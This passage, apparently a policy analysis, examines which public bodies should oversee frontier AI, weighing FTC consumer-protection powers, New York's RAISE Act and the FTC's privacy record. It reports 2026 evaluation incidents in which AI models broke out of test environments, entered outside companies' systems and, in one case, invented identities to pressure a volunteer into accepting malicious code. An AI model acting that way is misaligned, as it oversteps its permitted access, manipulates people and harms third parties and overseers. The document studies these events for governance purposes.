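# Consumer protection agencies, sectoral regulators or technical institutes: where to place oversight of frontier AI

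## What does overseeing frontier AI involve, and which bodies could do it?

Oversight of frontier AI is the work public bodies do to limit the risks from the most capable AI models and the companies that build them. It includes writing rules, testing models and intervening when something goes wrong. Governments have placed this work in very different kinds of bodies. The United Kingdom created a technical institute for it, New York State gave it to its financial regulator, and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and misleading business conduct, has applied its existing general powers.

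A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. "Most capable" is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers use proxies. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a general-purpose model counts as a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A revenue test of $500 million a year, counting affiliates, identifies the "large" frontier developers, who carry most of the duties. The compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer can calculate before a training run whether it will cross the line. But it is only a rough guide to danger, because a company that reaches the same capability with less computing power stays outside the law.

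The act mainly targets "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

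Ordinary consumer harm is a separate concern. A company may overstate how safe its chatbot is or mishandle users' conversations with it. Such harms are common and usually modest, and they leave victims who can complain. An agency can therefore still do some good by acting after the event, which would be too late in the case of a biological weapon.

### The testing incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, four developers and one government institute disclosed that models under test had entered, or tried to enter, outsiders' computer systems. All the cases occurred during cybersecurity evaluations, in which testers give a model a hacking exercise to measure what it can do, usually with the public product's safety filters switched off.

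On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and datasets, to look for the answers to their exercise. Hugging Face had detected and announced the intrusion before OpenAI traced it to its own models. A month later, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) described the episode as a "warning shot" and the models' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks. It also acknowledged that an internal team had seen early signs in late May, but that their significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident in July.

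OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic announced that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. The tests should have had no internet connection, but a configuration error at Irregular, the outside firm whose test environments Anthropic was using, had left one open. Anthropic judged this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the model's own tendency to behave as intended. By 9 September it had changed its mind, reporting a fourth incident, from January, and concluding that its models had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real and had acted recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment, and it engaged METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate.

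The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models in its own laboratory. Its *Incident Report*, published in early August, describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and an OpenAI model for the other two. In the worst case, an agent invented identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. Unlike the developers' tests, AISI's had internet access by design.

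Meta disclosed its case on 5 August. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributed it to a configuration error like the one at Anthropic, whereas OpenAI's models had escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw. Google was last, confirming in September that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. Its head of security engineering said that the model stopped each time it identified the companies as real. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reported that Google's confirmation came shortly after a newspaper report, although Irregular, which ran that test too, said that all the developers concerned had known since late July.

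Most of what the public knows about these events therefore comes from the companies, which disclosed it when they chose to or when a journalist forced them to. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, published an independent report on OpenAI's case. But anyone relying on Anthropic's July account would have accepted a diagnosis that the company dropped six weeks later. The developers were also slow to detect the events. Katie Moussouris, whose firm helps companies manage software vulnerabilities, told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, that she was taken aback by how long they took.

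### Five duties

The incidents help to separate five duties that discussions of "an AI regulator" tend to run together.

Setting rules means deciding what developers must do, such as how strictly they must isolate a test environment. In the summer of 2026, private contracts and company habit determined this. In August, a letter from a US senator's office called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations for frontier model evaluations (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

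Obtaining information means learning what happens inside a company, through routine reports, compulsory demands or inspection. How much a regulator learns depends on how the law is drafted. New York's RAISE Act requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but most of the 2026 cases would probably not have qualified. Nearly every kind of reportable incident involves death, bodily injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. OpenAI's case might fit that description, but Anthropic's probably would not, based on the company's own findings. The act also requires a public report when a company deploys a new model, but giving a model to an outside firm for evaluation does not count as deployment. Large developers must also send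 the state confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they agree on another schedule. Problems like those of 2026 would be most likely to appear in these summaries.

Testing models means running structured evaluations of what a model can do or tends to do, ideally with pre-release access so that the results are available before the public can use the model. Testing can reveal things that no document contains, but it can also miss serious problems. Anthropic acknowledged that its own pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Testing is also hazardous, as AISI found out, so a body that takes on this duty needs secure facilities and live monitoring, and somebody has to check that it has them.

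Enforcing rules means imposing consequences for breaking them. In New York, the attorney general does this and can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum penalty for a first violation is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share.

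The last duty is to act in an emergency, when a model or its misuse is doing damage and someone has to respond within hours. Hugging Face's own security staff stopped the July intrusion into its systems, and AISI shut down its own runs within an hour of discovering the problem. To do the same at a private company, a public authority would need to hear of the danger in time, understand it, and have the power to order a halt.

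Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency*, a commentary from the early months of the policy debate, divides the work more coarsely. It proposes a regulator that identifies risks, draws up codes of behaviour with industry, and enforces them. It does not treat testing or emergencies as separate duties, although these two depend most on technical staff. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026), would split testing itself among three sets of institutions: one to define what "safe" means, one to build the shared testing tools, and one to run the evaluations. Industry money would not fund the definitions.

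### Three kinds of home

A consumer protection agency polices unfair and misleading conduct across most of the economy. The FTC is the leading example and the one that has gone furthest in investigating the 2026 incidents. By mid-October it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible harm to consumers, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. A sectoral agency is responsible for one industry or type of product, such as medicines, aviation or banking. New York's Department of Financial Services is a sectoral agency, and legislators have now attached an office for frontier AI to it. An AI institute, such as AISI, is a government technical body that tests models and studies their risks.

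Some options fit none of these categories. In California, incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which is neither a business regulator nor a laboratory. Brookings argued for a new agency, partly because the FTC's main statute dates from 1914. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees US stockbrokers under a federal regulator. Developers would submit their models to it up to thirty days before release, voluntarily at first.

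The *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy organisation, sets out the trade-off between housing oversight in an existing body and creating a new one. An office inside an existing body, such as Commerce or the FTC, can start sooner, costs less and can use its host's legal powers, but the host may reshape the office's mission to fit its own older ones. A standalone agency avoids that problem and can build its own institutional memory, but it costs more to set up than any other option. The memo predates AI institutes and assumes that sectoral regulators will do most of the regulating, use by use. That approach suits a lending algorithm better than a general-purpose model whose problems appear before anyone has put it to use.

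### Four criteria

To compare these homes one needs tests that do not depend on an agency's own account of its strengths.

*Expertise* is the ability to understand and evaluate frontier models. The evidence for it is how many technical staff a body has, what it can pay them, its budget and its access to models. Nguyen and colleagues consider people who can test frontier capabilities in a scientifically valid way the scarcest resource, because that expertise is concentrated in the private sector. They add that companies grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time, so even a well-staffed body may see only what a developer chooses to show it.

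*Legal powers* are the easiest to check because they are set out in statute. They include the power to compel documents, inspect, issue binding orders, impose fines and keep a model off the market. It also matters whether one body holds all these powers or has to persuade another to act. New York's AI office, for example, receives the reports, but only the attorney general can sue for the penalties described above.

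*Capture risk* is the likelihood that regulation will steadily shift to serve the interests of the regulated industry. Nobody can measure this directly, so the comparison relies on indicators: who funds the body, where its staff come from and go to, and how much it needs the goodwill of the companies it oversees. The Special Competitive Studies Project warned that an authority funded by industry fees could come to look dependent on the companies paying them. New York charges large frontier developers for the cost of its office, but the levy is compulsory. This is less worrying than voluntary funding because a company cannot withhold the money to show displeasure and still operate lawfully in the state.

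*Continuity* is the likelihood that a body will keep its mandate, staff and knowledge when governments change. It depends on whether the body exists by statute or by a minister's decision, who controls its budget, how high its staff turnover is, and whether its head has removal protection, meaning they can be dismissed only for stated causes.

Improving a body on one criterion can weaken it on another. In the memo's comparison of staffing models, for example, rotating fellows from industry bring current knowledge at moderate cost, but they have conflicts of interest and take what they learn with them when they leave. Permanent staff are more independent and retain more institutional knowledge, but they are expensive and can lose touch with a fast-moving field.

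### Who holds which duty at the end of 2026

No single US body holds all five duties. The FTC applies a general statute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department tests models by agreement with developers, and the rules written specifically for frontier models come from the states. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to a Brookings guide to the law. The state's Office of Emergency Services also receives summaries of risk from internal use, according to the bill digest published by CalMatters. New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's AI office can write further rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

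The United Kingdom relies on AISI for testing and leaves most rules to existing regulators, each in its own field. The European Union has gone furthest in combining the duties in one body, the European Commission's AI Office.

| Duty | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting rules | California and New York legislatures; New York's AI office from January 2027 | Existing regulators, each in its own field | EU legislators, through the AI Act; AI Office for guidance |
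| Obtaining information | FTC, by compulsory demand; California's emergency services office, through reports; New York's AI office from January 2027 | AISI, by agreement with developers | AI Office, by compulsory request |
| Testing models | CAISI, by agreement with developers | AISI, by agreement with developers | AI Office, with a legal power to evaluate |
| Enforcing rules | FTC; state attorneys general | Existing regulators | European Commission, with power to fine |
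| Acting in an emergency | State and local authorities, alerted by 24-hour reports | General emergency and cybersecurity bodies | European Commission, with power to restrict a model's sale |

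## What can a consumer protection agency make a frontier developer do?

The FTC can pursue a frontier developer without an AI-specific law, because Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices and doesn't exempt AI companies. But Section 5 doesn't require developers to isolate test environments, report incidents or submit models for evaluation. To impose any of these requirements, the FTC must either prove that the company misled or injured consumers, or get it to agree to a settlement.

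### Deception and unfairness

The FTC set out three elements of deception in a 1983 policy statement that courts still apply. First, a claim, omission or practice must be likely to mislead. Second, it must be likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances. If the company was addressing a particular group, such as business customers, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would have understood it. Third, it must be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that express claims are material and usually treats safety claims the same way. It does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

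The FTC can find a practice unfair regardless of what the company has said about it. Under a test that Congress added to the FTC Act in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they could not reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. Substantial injury usually means lost money or a danger to health or safety, and a small loss spread over many people can qualify. The FTC may cite established public policy as supporting evidence, but not as its main reason. It therefore cannot find a way of building or testing AI unfair simply because it thinks society would be safer without that method.

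### From a demand for documents to a penalty

A contested case usually starts with a civil investigative demand, a compulsory order to hand over documents or testify. The recipient can ask the FTC's commissioners to narrow or cancel it. If the recipient refuses to comply, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand, and defying the court's order is contempt. Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, argue that such powers matter especially for AI because companies keep most of the important information confidential. Without these powers, a government would depend on whistleblowers, who risk their careers.

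On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation began before OpenAI's model escaped from its test environment, so the Hugging Face intrusion cannot have prompted it.

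On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi reported that the demands cover documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC needs both kinds of document for a deception case, because it has to compare what a company told its customers with what the company was actually doing.

An FTC investigation can put pressure on a company before the agency has proved anything. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A spokesperson told Curi that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them. Anthropic was presenting its share offering to investors that day and had warned them that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models.

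The investigation also extends to METR, the evaluation organisation that Anthropic engaged after its incidents. Capelouto and Gold describe METR as under investigation, while Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Investigation Into OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies* (2026) relays a CBS report that the FTC planned to request information from it. Whether METR is a suspect or a witness matters legally because Section 5 generally does not cover genuine non-profits such as METR, but the FTC can send a civil investigative demand to anyone who may hold relevant evidence. It can therefore obtain an independent evaluator's account of a developer's tests, which may be more candid than the developer's own. One risk is that developers and evaluators will write less down if they expect the FTC to read it.

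If the evidence gives the commissioners reason to believe that a company has broken the law, they can vote to issue a complaint. They can bring the case inside the agency, where an administrative law judge hears it and the commissioners rule on any appeal. If the FTC wins, it orders the company to stop the practice, and the company can challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The FTC can instead ask a federal court for an injunction, including a temporary one while the case is pending.

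A temporary injunction is the FTC's closest equivalent to an emergency power. But by statute the agency can go straight to court only when a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of an FTC case against the drug company Shire ViroPharma because the conduct had ended years earlier. A developer that had already repaired a faulty test environment could argue that its violation had also ended. If the court agreed, the FTC would have to use its slower internal procedure, which covers past conduct.

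Many companies settle instead. In a consent order, a company accepts binding duties, usually without admitting fault and often for twenty years. These duties can go well beyond stopping the practice in the complaint. The FTC's privacy settlements, for example, have required regular outside assessments. A settlement with a frontier developer could require it to isolate its test environments, keep complete logs of what its agents do, and pay an independent assessor to check both.

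An order that the FTC wins through litigation has to be more precise. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out the FTC's order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because it required a "reasonable" data security programme without telling the company what to do or stop doing. An order to contain AI agents "adequately" would probably fail for the same reason. To write an enforceable order, the FTC would need to know, before any court had ruled on the case, what adequate containment is in engineering terms.

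A company faces fines when it breaches an order. At the 2025 rate, the maximum is just over $53,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing failure can count as a separate violation. If a developer signed a consent order after its first containment failure, it could therefore face a large fine for a second failure but none for the first.

A later commission can also undo an order. In 2024 the FTC settled with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake consumer reviews. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. Zweifel-Keegan recounts in *A view from DC* that by the end of 2025, with Ferguson as chair, the agency had cancelled the order, concluding that the original case did not meet the requirements of Section 5.

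### What the FTC cannot do

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but there are two exceptions. It can seek penalties at once if the company broke certain rules or statutes, such as the federal law on children's online privacy, or if the company knew that the FTC had condemned the same practice in an earlier contested case. Neither exception helps much with containment failures, because no FTC rule or earlier case covers the testing of AI models.

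Getting money back for consumers has become harder too. For decades the FTC persuaded courts to order refunds under the provision that lets it seek injunctions. The Supreme Court ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lending business that a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. It held unanimously that the provision allows only injunctions. For most Section 5 violations, the FTC must now win its internal case before suing for refunds, and must then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A false safety claim might meet that standard if the company knew it was false, but a configuration error almost certainly would not.

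Instead of proving its point case by case, the FTC could in principle write a rule on AI testing. Sharma and Rozenshtein call rulemaking arguably the most important power agencies have, and think agencies can respond to new technology much faster than Congress. The FTC has less of this speed advantage than most agencies. To write a rule against an unfair or deceptive practice, it must show that the practice is prevalent, give advance notice, and hold a hearing if any interested person asks for one, with cross-examination on disputed facts where necessary. Congress imposed most of these steps in 1975. The FTC began such a proceeding on commercial surveillance and data security in August 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and had still not proposed a rule when its leadership changed in January 2025.

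A developer also doesn't need the FTC's permission to release a model, unlike a drug company, which needs a regulator's approval to sell a new medicine. To stop a release, the FTC would have to persuade a judge that the release itself would be unfair or deceptive. Developers also have no standing duty under Section 5 to tell the FTC when something goes wrong. The federal push for incident reporting has come instead from the president's AI task force, which Ferguson co-chairs. In October the task force announced an industry-wide mandate to report incidents immediately and fix them, according to Curi.

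### Could the FTC win a case over the testing incidents?

Suppose a developer falsely stated in a published document that it ran its hacking tests in environments with no route to the internet. No public evidence shows that OpenAI or Anthropic did this, but the FTC will be looking for this kind of statement in the marketing materials it has demanded. The FTC would presume the claim material because it is express and concerns safety. The company could not defend itself by saying it had believed the claim, even if an outside contractor had caused the error.

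The company's best reply would be that ordinary consumers do not read technical safety documents and would not choose a chatbot based on how its maker isolates tests. That argument would be fairly persuasive if the customers were users of a free chatbot. It would be much weaker if they were banks or hospitals that had compared developers' safety practices before buying, because the FTC could judge the company's claim about its safety practices by how those customers would have understood it.

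However, deception law penalises false or misleading statements, so a developer that says nothing about its tests gives the FTC little basis for a deception case. An omission can be deceptive, but normally only if it makes something else the company said misleading. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to publish less about safety.

Laws that require publication reduce this problem. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both make large developers publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, and a false statement in that framework could support an FTC case. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the FTC can also enforce the voluntary safety commitments that leading developers made at the White House in late September, since a company that breaks a public promise may be deceiving its customers. But the FTC can only enforce what the company chose to promise.

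The FTC could act on unfairness even where a developer had made no false statement. Two parts of the test are easy to meet in the Anthropic case. The three organisations whose systems its models entered could not reasonably have avoided the intrusions, because they had no part in the tests and did not know about them. Hacking tests are useful, but leaving their internet connection open by mistake brought no benefit to set against the harm. OpenAI would have a better argument on this second part, since its models escaped through a software flaw that nobody knew about. It could say that preventing the escape would have cost more than any sensible developer would spend.

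The difficult part is showing substantial injury to consumers. The public accounts describe intrusions into organisations' computer systems, not losses to members of the public. Hugging Face is a company, and it was not acting as OpenAI's customer when the agents broke in. The models were in testing, and some had never been on sale.

The argument for applying the unfairness test anyway rests on the FTC's past actions. Section 5 covers practices "in or affecting commerce" and does not require a sale or that the victims be the company's own customers. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld a ruling against a website that let people create cheques without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. Fraudsters used it to draw on the accounts of strangers, most of whom had never dealt with the site. A developer whose agents broke into a company and exposed its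 users' personal data would be in a similar position.

FTC chair Ferguson has argued that developers should answer for what their agents do. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he compared an agent to a tool at an event on 25 September and objected to language that treats agents as people because it shields the companies behind them. Consumer law is better suited to this approach than hacking law, because a finding of unfairness does not require intentional access to a computer. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly equipped to deal with agents. The main federal hacking statute requires someone to have accessed a computer intentionally, and in these cases it is hard to say that anyone did.

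The best counterargument comes from Ferguson's own dissent in the Rytr case. He argued that the FTC must prove substantial and unavoidable injury, and that punishing a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool stretches the agency's authority and discourages innovation. His injury argument applies to the 2026 incidents, though his misuse argument doesn't, since the developers or their contractors were running the agents themselves. If an intrusion that harms no consumer counts as consumer injury, Section 5 becomes a general law on the safety of computer systems, which Congress never passed. Courts may also be less forgiving than they once were because, as Sharma and Rozenshtein point out, the Supreme Court has ended the doctrine under which judges often deferred to an agency's reading of its own statute.

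The unfairness test is least suited to catastrophic risk. It requires an injury that has happened or is likely, whereas a catastrophe can be worth preventing even if it is improbable. In its 2016 ruling against LabMD, the FTC reasoned that a practice can be unfair if the possible injury is large, even if the probability is low. An appeals court suspended the order later that year in a preliminary ruling, which did not accept that "likely" could include something with a low likelihood. Sharma and Rozenshtein argue that agencies, unlike private plaintiffs, can act on potential or systemic risks before anyone is hurt, but the FTC can do so only if it can show that the injury is likely.

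An unfairness case over the incidents would therefore be strongest if the documents showed that AI agents had exposed personal data or cost people money. The agency would have the weakest case if a model behaved alarmingly in a properly sealed laboratory, although that could be the more important warning.

### The FTC's policy statement on AI

The FTC's main written account of how Section 5 applies to AI models is its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which is about companies that secretly steer a model's answers for ideological or other reasons. The FTC proposed the statement on 1 July 2026, in response to a presidential order of December 2025.

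The reasoning is that AI companies have implied, through their advertising and the purpose of the product, that its answers will be accurate, objective and useful. A company that deliberately designs its system to pursue some other aim without telling users may be deceiving them. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that ordinary mistakes caused by the limits of the technology generally do not count as deception. A company can protect itself by disclosing such an aim prominently, but not by mentioning it only in its terms of service.

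The proposal also targets state law. Colorado can hold AI companies liable for discriminatory results when customers use their systems, and the FTC thinks this may push the companies to alter accurate answers. The FTC (2026) described such a law in its announcement as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal rules, meaning that federal law would override it. Branch (2026) notes in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter* that the FTC acknowledged its statute contains no provision expressly overriding state law.

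The digital rights group EFF (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. It argued that the proposal goes beyond Section 5 and would violate the constitutional protection of free speech by having the FTC judge which AI answers are accurate enough. EFF also warned that the proposal's vague standards would make it easier for officials to pressure developers informally.

A policy statement does not bind courts, so this one matters mostly as a guide to what the FTC may do next. Its reasoning about implied claims could be useful for safety. A developer that advertises its models as rigorously tested arguably implies that the tests were sound and that it has not hidden serious failures. But the FTC chose to apply this reasoning to ideological bias and use it against state regulation. California's and New York's frontier laws are less exposed than Colorado's because they mainly require plans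 and reports, not changes to models' answers. The statement still shows how much the use of a general power depends on the priorities of the agency's leaders.

### The state lawsuits

State attorneys general enforce consumer laws similar to Section 5, often with stronger penalties. On 14 October, the day the FTC sent its demands, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the complaints. Many of the accusations resemble those that states had made against Meta over social media, in cases settled in August.

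Most of the allegations concern what ChatGPT says to its users. Iowa alleges that it gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, according to Arab News' *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). These are traditional consumer claims, with identifiable victims who used the product. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT has protections for different age groups.

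Arkansas's 73-page complaint goes further by also citing the escapes from test environments, including the Hugging Face intrusion, Stan (2026) reported in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*. The state wants $10,000 per violation, another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person, and refunds for users. The total penalty would depend heavily on what the court counted as a violation. At $10,000 each, 100,000 misled users would mean $1 billion, while fifty misleading statements would mean $500,000.

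Arkansas also asks the court to stop OpenAI testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work, and to ban models that can improve themselves until the company shows that they will act in line with human values. Florida's Attorney General sued OpenAI in June under the state's law on deceptive and unfair practices, and in September asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development while the case continues.

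These requests would turn a consumer lawsuit into something close to a licensing system, and they seem unlikely to succeed in full. An injunction normally has to fit the violation. If OpenAI told users that its chatbot was safer than it was, the obvious remedies are to correct the claim, fix the product and compensate the users. A ban on testing unreleased models is much harder to connect to what customers were told. It could also make models less safe, since testing is how developers discover dangerous behaviour. A judge would have to decide when the safeguards were good enough, with no statutory standard to apply and no technical staff. Judges in different states could reach different conclusions about the same model.

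### Which limits belong to the FTC alone?

Some of the FTC's weaknesses come from American law and are not inherent to consumer protection agencies. The state suits suggest this, because Arkansas can seek penalties for a first violation. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can go further, deciding that a company has broken consumer law and fining it without going to court.

The CMA also used to need a court, but since April 2025 the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has let it fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover itself, even for a first violation. It can also order companies to compensate consumers, and it can fine those that fail to hand over information. Companies can appeal to a court. The CMA opened its first cases under these powers in November 2025, over online pricing and sales tactics.

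The maximum CMA fine for a developer with annual revenue of $500 million would be $50 million, fifty times New York's maximum for a first violation of the RAISE Act. The FTC usually could not impose any fine under Section 5. Congress could give the FTC the power to impose similar fines. It could also amend the statute to reverse the effect of the *AMG* ruling, and simplify the FTC rulemaking procedure that Congress itself made slow.

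But the CMA cannot approve a frontier model before release either, and its consumer powers are even less suited to the hacking incidents. British consumer law protects individuals acting mainly for non-business purposes, and most of its general bans on unfair conduct apply only if a practice is likely to change the average consumer's decision about a product. The CMA might have a case, and could impose a serious fine, if a developer told British customers that its tests were isolated when they were not. But if the developer had said nothing and its unreleased model had broken into a company's servers, the CMA would have no consumer decision to examine.

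## What does the FTC's privacy record show?

The FTC has already tried to use Section 5 to oversee one fast-moving technology industry. It brought its first internet privacy case in 1998, when Congress had barely regulated online business, and its record since then is the best available evidence of how it might handle frontier AI developers.

### How settlements came to work as law

When Congress urged the FTC to look into consumer privacy in 1995, the United States had separate laws for cable records, video rentals and a few other kinds of data, but no general privacy statute. Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, describe how the agency filled the gap. It first encouraged companies to regulate themselves, because it feared that rules would stifle online commerce. Companies published privacy policies, and the FTC treated a broken policy as a deceptive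 practice. It did not have to show that customers had lost anything. The few customers who sued for breach of contract mostly failed, often because they could not show a loss.

The FTC found it harder to act against companies that had made no privacy promises. In 2003 California narrowed this gap by requiring commercial websites that collect Californians' personal information to post a privacy policy, which gave the FTC more promises to enforce. SB 53 and the RAISE Act may now give it more promises to enforce on AI safety.

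The FTC filed just over 170 privacy complaints between 1997 and early 2014, about ten a year, and nearly all ended in settlements rather than court decisions. The model dates from 2002, when the drug company Eli Lilly settled charges that it had exposed the email addresses of people taking Prozac. Later cases copied that framework, according to the IAPP, the professional association for privacy specialists. Solove and Hartzog argue that the settlements still came to work like common law, which judges build up case by case. Lawyers studied each settlement and told their clients what to change. The FTC also began to object to more than broken promises, including retroactive policy changes and unfair default settings.

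The comparison with common law is a little generous. A judge hears both sides and publishes reasons, whereas a consent order, as IAPP (2018) pointed out, is a contract that the agency and the company's lawyers negotiate in private, wording each clause to limit its scope. It binds only the company that signed it, and a second violation often falls outside the wording of the first settlement. Still, without waiting for Congress, the FTC, a small agency, influenced how companies across the economy handled data. It had less success with some of the largest companies that had signed its orders.

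### Google, Facebook and Twitter

All three companies came under FTC orders in 2011 or 2012, and all three later paid to settle charges that they had broken them.

| Company | First order | Alleged breach began | How it came to light | Settlement | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2011 | 2011 | Press report, February 2012 | August 2012 | $22.5 million |
| Facebook | August 2012 | December 2012 | Press reports, March 2018 | July 2019 | $5 billion |
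| Twitter | March 2011 | May 2013 | Twitter's own disclosure, 2019 | May 2022 | $150 million |

Google's first order settled charges about Buzz, its social network. According to the FTC (2012), Google then told users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would block its advertising cookies, small files that track browsing, but used an exception in those settings to place them anyway. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher, found the code, and Inside Privacy traces the first public scrutiny to an article in the *Wall Street Journal*. The FTC settled the case six months later. Google had to disable the cookies, but the settlement did not change its privacy programme or the outside checks on it.

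Facebook's case took much longer. The FTC's 2012 order barred the company from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required it to get users' express consent before overriding their settings. Four months later, according to the FTC, Facebook removed a warning from its main privacy page that apps used by a person's friends could collect that person's data, though the collection continued. In April 2014 Facebook announced that it would stop the practice, but it privately gave existing apps another year, and the FTC alleged that some sharing went on until at least June 2018.

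One of those apps was a personality quiz whose developer passed data about tens of millions of people to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook knew this by December 2015, according to the SEC's *Complaint* (2019), in which the US securities regulator accused the company of misleading investors. The FTC opened its investigation in March 2018, after journalists broke the story.

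The new order changed far more than Google's settlement had. Facebook had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance quarterly, with personal liability for false statements. The company also had to review the privacy risks of every new product before launch and report incidents affecting 500 or more users within 30 days. A similar order could make a frontier developer assess its models before deployment and report containment failures. In return for accepting the new order, Facebook was released from any claim that it had violated the 2012 order before 12 June 2019, including violations the FTC had not discovered.

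Twitter's first FTC order followed two data breaches. The Department of Justice's *Twitter Agrees with DOJ and FTC to Pay $150 Million Civil Penalty* describes how Twitter then told users that it was collecting their phone numbers and email addresses for account security, but also used them to help advertisers target people. More than 140 million users gave Twitter these details, according to the FTC. The practice lasted six years, and Twitter itself revealed it, as Pixel Envy's *FTC Fines Twitter $150 Million for Using Security Features for Targeted Advertising* notes. The 2022 order banned Twitter from profiting from the data. It also required a written privacy review before any new product that collects private information, and reports of incidents affecting 250 or more users.

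Whether the fines were large depends on the comparison. 9to5Mac calculated that Google's fine equaled about five hours of its revenue. The fine was also more than five times Google's gain from the violation, according to *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (Chopra, 2019). A fine of five times the gain deters a company that simply weighs costs against benefits only if it thinks its chance of being caught is above one in five. Facebook and Twitter went five or six years without being caught, so a company might reasonably have thought its chance was much lower.

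Chopra, one of two commissioners who voted against the Facebook settlement, argued that Facebook's potential liability was probably far greater than $5 billion and that the majority had cited no analysis of what the company had gained. Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019) replied in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips and Christine S. Wilson* that the penalty was about 9 per cent of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23 per cent of its profit, and that no judge was likely to have imposed anything close to it. They had good grounds for this last claim, because the highest penalty a court had awarded in an FTC consumer case was $168 million, against the satellite television company Dish Network, where the theoretical maximum was more than $727 billion. Multiplying $53,000 by the number of violations is therefore a poor guide to what a frontier developer would pay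 for breaking an order.

Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, told senators in 2022 that one-off fines did not worry Twitter much and that it feared the French data protection regulator more than the FTC.

### What the outside assessors missed

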